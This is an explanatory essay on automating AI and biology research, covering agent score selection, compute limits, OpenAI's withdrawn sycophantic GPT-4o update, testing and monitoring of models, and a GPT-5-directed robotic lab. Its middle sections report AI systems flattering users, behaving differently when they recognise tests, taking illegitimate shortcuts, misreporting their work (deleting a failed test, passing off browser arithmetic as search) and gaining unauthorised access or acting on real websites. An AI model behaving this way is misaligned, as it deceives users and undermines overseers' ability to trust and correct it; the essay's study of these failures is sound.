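An agent that keeps the best of hundreds of scores will also keep some that were lucky. Suppose none of 700 changes has any effect, but chance varies the score with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best change will still look about 0.003 better than average. The biggest late discovery in SkyPilot's search improved the score by only about 0.001, so this much luck would be enough to hide a real improvement of that size or produce a false one.

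Rerunning the winning changes solves much of this problem. Microsoft does the same at Bing when an experiment gives a surprising result. At 25 cents a run, repeating each of 20 winning changes ten times would cost about $50. Repeats cannot help if the score no longer measures what the researchers want.

That happened in a much larger experiment at Amazon. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter model for a public contest in solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, seven agents changed the training data or method, while an eighth kept the standard method for comparison. Each agent trained a model and reported the results, which another agent used to plan the next round. The final model scored 0.86 on the contest's public leaderboard and ranked eighth of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

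In the early rounds the agents tried to raise an internal test score, mainly by working on equation puzzles, where the model was weakest. They eventually raised its score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, and the overall internal score to a record 0.93–0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed at 0.84–0.85. The planning agent noticed the mismatch and began asking for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

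Shi and colleagues reasonably call this a discovery, but the agent could make it only because it had a second score to check against. The agent also consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the final 0.86 is not a completely independent test either. With so few candidates, the effect of selection is probably small.

### When an experiment no longer takes five minutes

With small models, researchers can rerun an experiment with a doubtful result for a few cents. Shi and colleagues had to wait hours or days for each result, and every repeat required another full training run on a GPU cluster. They estimate very roughly that one trial was a thousand times more demanding than one in autoresearch.

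This changed how they organised the agents. In their first design, specialist agents passed unfinished work to one another, and it failed because errors and random variation built up. They switched to identical agents that each ran a whole experiment and always started from the same standard version. Ning and colleagues' specialists did better, probably because each also submitted complete experiments and shared only measured results.

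Because a full pre-training run takes so long, researchers at the leading laboratories test most ideas on smaller models. The computing power they use for this, called experiment compute, is a large share of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of it.

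More agents don't remove this limit. If a laboratory reserved 10,000 H100s for experiments, it could run 2.9 million five-minute tests a day on single chips. But if a realistic test needed 1,000 chips for a week, the laboratory could run only ten at a time, or about 520 a year, and each would cost about $500,000 at November's rental price. Thousands more agents could propose better tests, but they would have to wait for the same chips.

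Judging ideas before running experiments on them then becomes worthwhile. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two ideas from published papers had scored better in experiments. It chose correctly 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. On unpublished ideas, the model was right about 64% of the time.

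Even a mediocre model can save a laboratory a lot of money by screening ideas before testing. If 3% of ideas work, as in Karpathy's trial, the laboratory needs about 35 tests to find one that does. Suppose the model selects 70% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. The laboratory then needs only about 16 tests per success, although it never tries 30% of the good ideas. This saves about $5 per success if a test costs 25 cents, and nearly $10 million if it costs $500,000.

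### How much could unlimited research labour help?

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour, including the work of AI agents, and K be experiment compute, both measured as multiples of today's amount. With equal weights, the pace of progress is

pace = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls below zero, the scarcer input matters more, and in the extreme case extra labour is useless without extra compute. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

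If ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at today's level (K = 1), L^−0.2 shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and the pace approaches (½)^−5 = 32.

| Research labour, compared with today | Pace of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

A ceiling of 32 is still very high, because at that speed a year's progress would take less than 12 days. The ceiling is also extremely sensitive to ρ. It is less than 6 at −0.4 and 1,024 at −0.1, and there is no ceiling at zero or above. Predicting what very large numbers of AI researchers could do would require a far more precise estimate of ρ than the available data allow.

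Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and researchers as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, meaning that compute and labour replace each other easily. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest current models, the elasticity was about zero. In the equal-weights formula, a thousand times more labour would make progress more than 300 times faster under the higher estimate, but no faster under the lower one.

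The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Spending data from four companies isn't enough to tell, especially since almost all of it comes from years when people did nearly all the research. Karpathy's result on the 24-layer model is some evidence that they can, but the batch-size reversal shows that small experiments can also mislead. Tests across a wide range of model sizes would be more informative than either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

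Davidson (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues against a hard compute limit. Most estimates of ρ come from ordinary industries, where the amounts of labour and capital change modestly, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase in labour. Researchers with almost unlimited help could also design experiments more carefully, stop bad runs early and make code more efficient. Some improvements, such as better tools for a model that is already trained, need little experiment compute.

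Davidson also points out that, as the largest models grew, laboratories could run fewer experiments at that size, yet their methods kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers don't need many full-size experiments, but weaker evidence that they don't need more compute, because the total available for smaller experiments was growing rapidly in the same years.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

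In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Autoresearch is only a partial example because, as Kahn notes, the agent improves a much smaller model rather than itself. Shi and colleagues propose a tougher standard, that a system must be able to carry out the whole post-training of a leading model. They present their 30-billion-parameter result as a step toward that standard. They have also run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with at those sizes.

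Whether the process accelerates depends both on compute and on whether each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. SkyPilot's search slowed almost to a halt within a day, as one would expect with a fixed five-minute test and a small program. Karpathy's agent found another 8% improvement in its second round, after it received a new source of ideas. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as original as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Agents that depend on published ideas could run short of them, but they would first have many combinations to try.

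The supply of capable research labour is growing fast. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

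These results are strong evidence that agents have the skill for much of this work. However, they measure only L in the production function, not K. If L keeps growing at this rate while the number of chips grows more slowly, progress will depend increasingly on how much agents can learn from each experiment. METR finds that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but on those tasks an agent has no metric like bits per byte that it can check within five minutes to see whether a change helped.

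## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn within days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a new version of the model GPT-4o. The update had done well in the company's tests, but it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI had first tried its change on a small group of live users, in an A/B test, and the good results were part of the reason it released the update.

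### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Developers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones into one new version. They train the model on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning. In this step the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

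The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking switches when user ratings make up one third of the total.

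OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have caused the problem. Bing's software checks for such interactions every night, but testing combinations of changes to a model's training means training a separate model for each one, and ten changes make 45 pairs.

### What the four reviews found

OpenAI put the new version through four kinds of review:

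| Review | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
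| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written principles for its models discourage it. Yet none of the tests that decided a release measured it. The expert testers did not name it either, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between releasing the update because the numbers were favourable and holding it back because testers felt a vague unease. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

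Bing is usually right to follow test results over expert opinion, because experts are poor at guessing which changes users will like. But OpenAI's testers had noticed something that the A/B test did not measure, so its favourable result was no reason to discount their doubts. The test was also less independent than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn good ones. A larger test would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

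Amazon could compare its planning agent's internal score with its leaderboard score. OpenAI's second source of evidence was a feeling among experts, which is easier to overrule than a number.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI gives this timeline:

- On Thursday 24 April it started the rollout, and on Friday it finished.
- Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted.
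- Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This needed no retraining and reduced much of the problem.
- On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Noticing a fault within three days and removing it within five would be remarkably fast in a hospital or a drug company. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which means at least 71 million on an average day. If all of them had used the update, and it had given each a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per day, it would have seriously harmed about 70 people a day.

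OpenAI does not estimate how much harm the update did, but says the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company was only beginning to recognise how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### What a thumbs-up cannot measure

Suppose a user who is angry with an employer asks ChatGPT whether to resign that afternoon. If ChatGPT calls the plan brave, the user may give the answer a thumbs-up within seconds. Any regret about resigning would come weeks later and probably never enter OpenAI's data. A rating is thus a surrogate endpoint and, like the number of searches at Bing, can rise while the later outcome gets worse.

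OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less when someone grows dependent on a chatbot and remains satisfied with it.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how long developers should keep evaluating their models, argues that dependency and loss of skill build up over months and that static tests before release cannot detect them even in principle. This is true of tests that use a fixed list of questions. A developer could still follow volunteers for several months before a general release, as drug companies do, but it could then no longer update its model every few weeks or months.

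Detecting the flattery in the April update did not require such a long trial, whatever effects it had on people's lives later, because it was visible in single answers. OpenAI recognised the problem over a weekend. A test that gave the model bad plans and counted how often it praised them would probably have caught it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that behavioural problems can block a release even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional early-access stage for users willing to give direct feedback.

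### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test

A new sycophancy test covers one more kind of failure, but there may be others that nobody has thought to test for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Developers also decide most of this testing for themselves, since only a few jurisdictions have begun to require it by law.

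Chatbots are hard to test partly because people use them in so many ways. Engineers could have tested CrowdStrike's faulty rule type by trying a specific value in each of its 21 fields. But people ask chatbots for help with contracts, homework, code and grief, and they phrase each request in their own way. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ different messages of only 20 pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, so developers test a sample and hope that real use resembles it.

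Even the format of a question affects the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models in several formats, including multiple-choice questions and scaffolds, which are programs that let a model work as an agent. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. If a developer tests a model without a scaffold and then sells it as an agent, the test results may therefore not fully apply to the product.

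Tests also become less useful over time. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. Test answers also leak. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and public code discussions. A model can come across them during the test, so a high score may reflect finding the published answers.

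Developers can instead use a red team, a group of people who try to make the model misbehave and adapt their attacks to it. This finds faults that a fixed test would miss, but the results depend heavily on who is on the team, how long they have and what tools they can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a failure to find risks as evidence that the risks are low.

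### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently as a result, which a drug in a trial cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this has become more common. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

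A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, during automated audits to see whether such suspicion changed the model's behavior. A second model classified 43% of the transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without that information.

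Small experiments suggest that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement lowered the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

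OpenAI also found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

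The two findings are more consistent than they first appear, because the sentence peralice added told the model both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. In both experiments, what the model infers about the purpose seems to matter more than whether it infers that it is being tested. This makes the error hard to correct. Developers can't subtract a fixed percentage from every result, because the size and even the direction of the gap between behavior in tests and in ordinary use vary by model and test.

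### Tests made from real conversations

One response is to make the test nearly identical to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discard the old model's reply.
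3. The new model writes a reply in its place.
4. Other models check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new kinds.
5. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with their forecasts.

They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, the forecast might be 15 or about 7.

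The simulation was best at predicting large changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half between releases. In 12 of the 13 cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7.

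The simulation did less well against an even simpler forecast, that nothing would change from the previous model. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Many rates had barely changed, which made the simpler forecast hard to beat. Where a rate did change by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. These large changes matter most to a developer, but the developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much.

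The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that the automated search would have discovered calculator hacking before it reached users in an earlier model, GPT-5.1.

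Replaying conversations seems to solve most of the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real or as tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet a service with 500 million conversations a week would produce about 50 such failures every week. Developers still need red teams to look for dangerous behaviour this rare.

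This method would probably have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update if someone had told the checking model to look for it. It would not have revealed a slowly growing dependency, because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation and the user never responds to it.

Outside researchers can rarely use the method with private conversations because, as OpenAI points out, companies usually cannot share them. OpenAI therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice if a company's published figures are badly wrong.

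### A false tip that nobody noticed

ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, and their complaints helped OpenAI recognise it. When an agent works alone, there may be no user to notice its mistake. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the form for tips from the public, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

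The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic itself had taken more than two months to discover it (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes this and other unintended actions on real websites, and judges that those found so far had minimal real-world impact.

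A rough formula shows why the delay was so much longer than OpenAI's:

average wait for the first report = 1 ÷ (cases per day × chance that a case leads to a report)

If a million people a day see a flattering answer and one in 10,000 complains, the company receives a hundred complaints a day, the first within about 15 minutes. If an agent makes one mistake a day on somebody else's website, and one in a hundred of the people affected works out what happened and reports it, the average wait for a report is 100 days. A fault that does little damage each time can therefore last much longer than one that annoys many people.

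Some failures make users less likely to complain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A user who believes such a report has no reason to complain and may well give it a thumbs-up. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to find failures from the way users respond. This is promising for errors that users notice, but much less so for false reports that they believe.

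To find failures that went unseen, someone has to read the records. Anthropic did this for security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Its 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

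So Anthropic had evidence of the January incident in its own files for about seven months. The technology didn't require such a delay, and the later search shows that software can now read enormous numbers of records. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that among small firms the share is 9%.

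### What a rollback can undo

OpenAI could replace the April update within a day because the model ran on the company's servers rather than on users' devices. Once OpenAI restored the old version on those servers, everyone could use it without installing anything.

The weights of an open-weight model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, even without an internet connection. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete the existing copies or know how many there are. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt would not work either, because whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system prompt.

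This control also exposes users of hosted models to bad updates, since the company can make a model worse overnight as well as repair it. A hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps the version it has tested until it chooses another, and outside researchers can examine the same version. Open weights therefore protect users from a bad update, but the developer can't withdraw a bad release. A developer can reduce that risk by hosting the model for some months before publishing the weights, while a rollback is still possible. The wait would reveal faults like the flattery, which users notice within days, more reliably than faults like the false tip.

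Even when a model runs on the company's own servers, a rollback changes only future answers. OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already followed, and replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 would not have removed the tip from the police site's records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that repairs after release disrupt the work of people who rely on a model, which gives a company a reason to hesitate before making them.

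## A language model directing a robotic biology laboratory

OpenAI could change, test and replace ChatGPT without handling anything physical, but a biologist testing a new mixture of chemicals has to make it and then wait for it to react. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, announced that they had automated much of this work by connecting the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design more. In six months the project produced a recipe that makes a test protein for about 40% less than the best published recipe.

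### Making protein without living cells

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its DNA into living cells and waiting for the cells to grow. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open and keep the contents, called lysate, which can still read DNA and build proteins. They add the DNA for the protein they want, energy sources, building blocks and salts, and the mixture makes the protein in a tube. Finding a good recipe is difficult because the ingredients interact, so an addition that helps one mixture may ruin another.

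This task suited a fast test cycle unusually well. Staff prepared the lysate in batches beforehand, so nobody had to grow cells during a test. The protein glows green, so a machine could measure its amount from its brightness, without purifying it. The tests involved no animals or patients. Each reaction needed only 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water, and the ingredients for that amount of the best recipe cost less than three cents, excluding the cost of plates, robots and staff.

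### From a design to a measurement

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe what happened in each round:

1. GPT-5 designed plates, which are plastic trays with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus samples for calibration and comparison.
2. Software checked that each design had the right layout, used only available ingredients and kept to the permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the researchers asked for twice as many as they needed.
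3. Robots filled the wells. One machine used sound waves to move tiny droplets of the ingredients, and others added buffer, DNA and lysate.
4. The plates sat at 30°C, usually for 20 hours but for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.
5. Robots diluted the mixtures and measured their brightness, and software converted this into an amount of protein.
6. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

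People prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the programs that controlled the robots, so GPT-5 mainly had to fill in the recipes.

Only two of 480 plates had basic design faults. In one, GPT-5's design called for less buffer to make room for other ingredients, but the amount of buffer was fixed, so the mixtures exceeded the intended volume. The team added a check to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well.

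Inconsistent results were a bigger problem at first. Copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%, as recorded in GPT-5's notes. Staff then changed some of the stock solutions, for example by diluting them so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%.

### Where the six months went

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that a cycle took about an hour and that the project ran more than 36,000 tests in two months. The hour covers only GPT-5's analysis and design. The six rounds took six months, according to Smith and colleagues, and the two months cover only the last three. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also counts the two months from when GPT-5 gained access to a computer, the web and relevant papers. The first three rounds therefore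 took about 40 days each and the last three about 20.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any results; staff improved the stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 used the first results and suggested new ingredients |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the suggested ingredients became available |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 gained web access, analysis tools and the paper describing the existing record; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
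| 5 | 62 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | The team began scoring GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

These 480 plates tested 29,527 different mixtures. The total of 36,000 mixtures includes about 100 further plates.

A 20-day round lasts 480 hours. GPT-5's hour was about 0.2% of that, and a 20-hour incubation was about 4%. Smith and colleagues don't publish a timetable for the rest, but they describe a lot of other work that could account for it. The robots processed dozens of plates on machines shared with other projects. Staff bought new ingredients, grew bacteria for fresh lysate, ordered DNA from an outside supplier and retested the best mixtures by hand.

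A faster model would therefore have saved almost no time. With ingredients ready and machines reserved for a small batch, a round could probably take about two days. But GPT-5 did save time compared with a person, because the last round alone needed nearly 10,000 recipes, and nobody could write that many sensible recipes in an hour.

Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) set the previous record in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, testing 1,231 recipes in 43 rounds, some of them in parallel. This took about 175 hours of laboratory work and $8.35 worth of small-molecule ingredients. Ginkgo's robots tested 24 times as many recipes in a seventh as many rounds. Automation made each round much bigger, but it gave GPT-5 fewer chances to learn from one round before starting the next.

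### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

At the same ingredient prices, the record recipe cost $698 per gram of protein and the new one cost $422. The new recipe also made 27% more protein per litre.

Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the record recipe's cost. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, with more than four-fifths of the saving coming from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 was probably responsible for little of that part of the saving. But it found mixtures that made more protein with less of the expensive ingredients.

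The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received new tools and the record-holders' paper. Staff improved the DNA and lysate at the same time, so nobody can tell from this experiment which change mattered most. Michael Jewett, who led the record-holding group, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

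Buntz gives more weight to GPT-5's suggestion, made before it saw the paper, to replace one expensive type of building block with a cheaper one. That change had been central to Jewett's savings. However, some of the older recipes that Olsen and colleagues list for comparison already used the cheaper type, so GPT-5 may have learned the idea from published work. The suggestion was still useful, but it is weak evidence of original insight.

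The project also didn't compare the language model with an ordinary search algorithm using the same robots. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests on autoresearch, such algorithms roughly matched the best agent, so one would have been a strong baseline here too. Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, had already automated this kind of search with active learning, in which software picks the experiments likely to be most informative.

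Grading designs before testing them didn't clearly help either. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded GPT-5's designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without grading.

All the authors work or have worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the project. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has since planned a protein design contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*.

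### From plates to tubes and other proteins

The robots searched for recipes in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The two tests ranked recipes differently:

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Protein in tubes (g/L) | Protein in plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
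| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Best all-round new recipe | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| New recipe with the highest plate result | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

In plates, the cheapest recipe looked only slightly better than the old record, so a team that kept only the top plate results would have missed it. The researchers found it because they retested a varied selection of good mixtures. The plate test predicted the retest results imperfectly even though it measured the same protein, made with the same kind of lysate, and predicting whether a drug will help a patient is far harder.

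The team also tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory method detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Olsen and colleagues had made more than 20 proteins with their older recipe and had checked it at three sites. There is therefore better evidence that the older recipe works for general use, although the new one is cheaper for the protein that GPT-5 worked on.

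### What ordinary laboratory tests cost

Malina gives typical times and costs for laboratory work. Putting the gene for a glowing protein into bacteria takes a few days and costs less than $100 in a laboratory with standard equipment. The company Plasmidsaurus reads the sequence of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, overnight for $15. Another company, Adaptyv Bio, tests whether designed proteins bind to a target and guarantees results within three weeks. Even the quickest and cheapest of Malina's mouse experiments takes two weeks and costs $1,000, which is about 4,000 times the duration and cost of a five-minute autoresearch run on one rented GPU.

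In *Why is progress slow in generative AI for biology?*, Carlin blames slow progress on the cost of checking results. People can read a paragraph and tell at once whether it makes sense. To check a designed protein, they usually have to make its DNA, put it into cells, grow the cells, extract the protein and test what it does. This explains much of the difference in speed, but instant judgments of text can be wrong, as users' thumbs-up ratings of ChatGPT were.

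Slow growth and destructive measurements cause some of the delay in biology, and uncontrolled variables add more. Malina mentions vibrations from building work next door and mutations. In *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, Carroll (2026), a biologist, describes needing coconut water to help plant cells recover after losing their walls. Nobody knew exactly which substances in it did this, and processed coconut water didn't work, so Carroll cycled to a shop for a fresh coconut and cracked it in the laboratory.

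Suppliers also cause delays, but these are easier to avoid. Once a laboratory has checked that a contractor's process works, switching to another is expensive and risky, so slow contractors keep their customers. Malina suggests publishing rankings of contractors by speed and reliability. Plasmidsaurus shows that at least some of these services could be much faster.

In March 2026 Ginkgo began letting outside researchers send experiments to its robots, starting at $39 a run. This could make testing much easier for small laboratories, but also for people with harmful aims. OpenAI acknowledges that models that can improve laboratory methods may affect biosecurity. The automatic checks in the GPT-5 project tested whether the robots could carry out a design, so a service open to outsiders also needs to check what its customers are making.

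### When a robot is worth programming

According to *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, most laboratory tasks can be automated, but laboratories repeat few of them often enough to make automation worthwhile. In the essay's example, an engineer needs 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to set up a new procedure. This $4,000 adds 40 cents to the cost of each run if the laboratory runs the procedure 10,000 times, but $80 if it runs it only 50 times.

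runs needed to break even = set-up cost ÷ saving per run

If the robot saves $20 of labour per run, the laboratory needs 200 runs to recover the cost of the engineer's 40 hours of set-up work. If a coding agent cut that work to four hours, the laboratory would need only 20 runs. Language models may therefore speed up more laboratory work by making robots easier to program than by choosing experiments for them. Kelly told Pharmaceutical Technology that conventional automated equipment has to repeat yesterday's experiment, and that Ginkgo wants scientists to be able to order any experiment they like.

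Carroll expects automation to spread one task at a time, starting with those that laboratories repeat most. Unusual procedures, such as the one with the coconut, may have to wait until robots can do general skilled work like plumbing. He also says that automating the gene-copying work in his PhD would simply have given him more time at the microscope.

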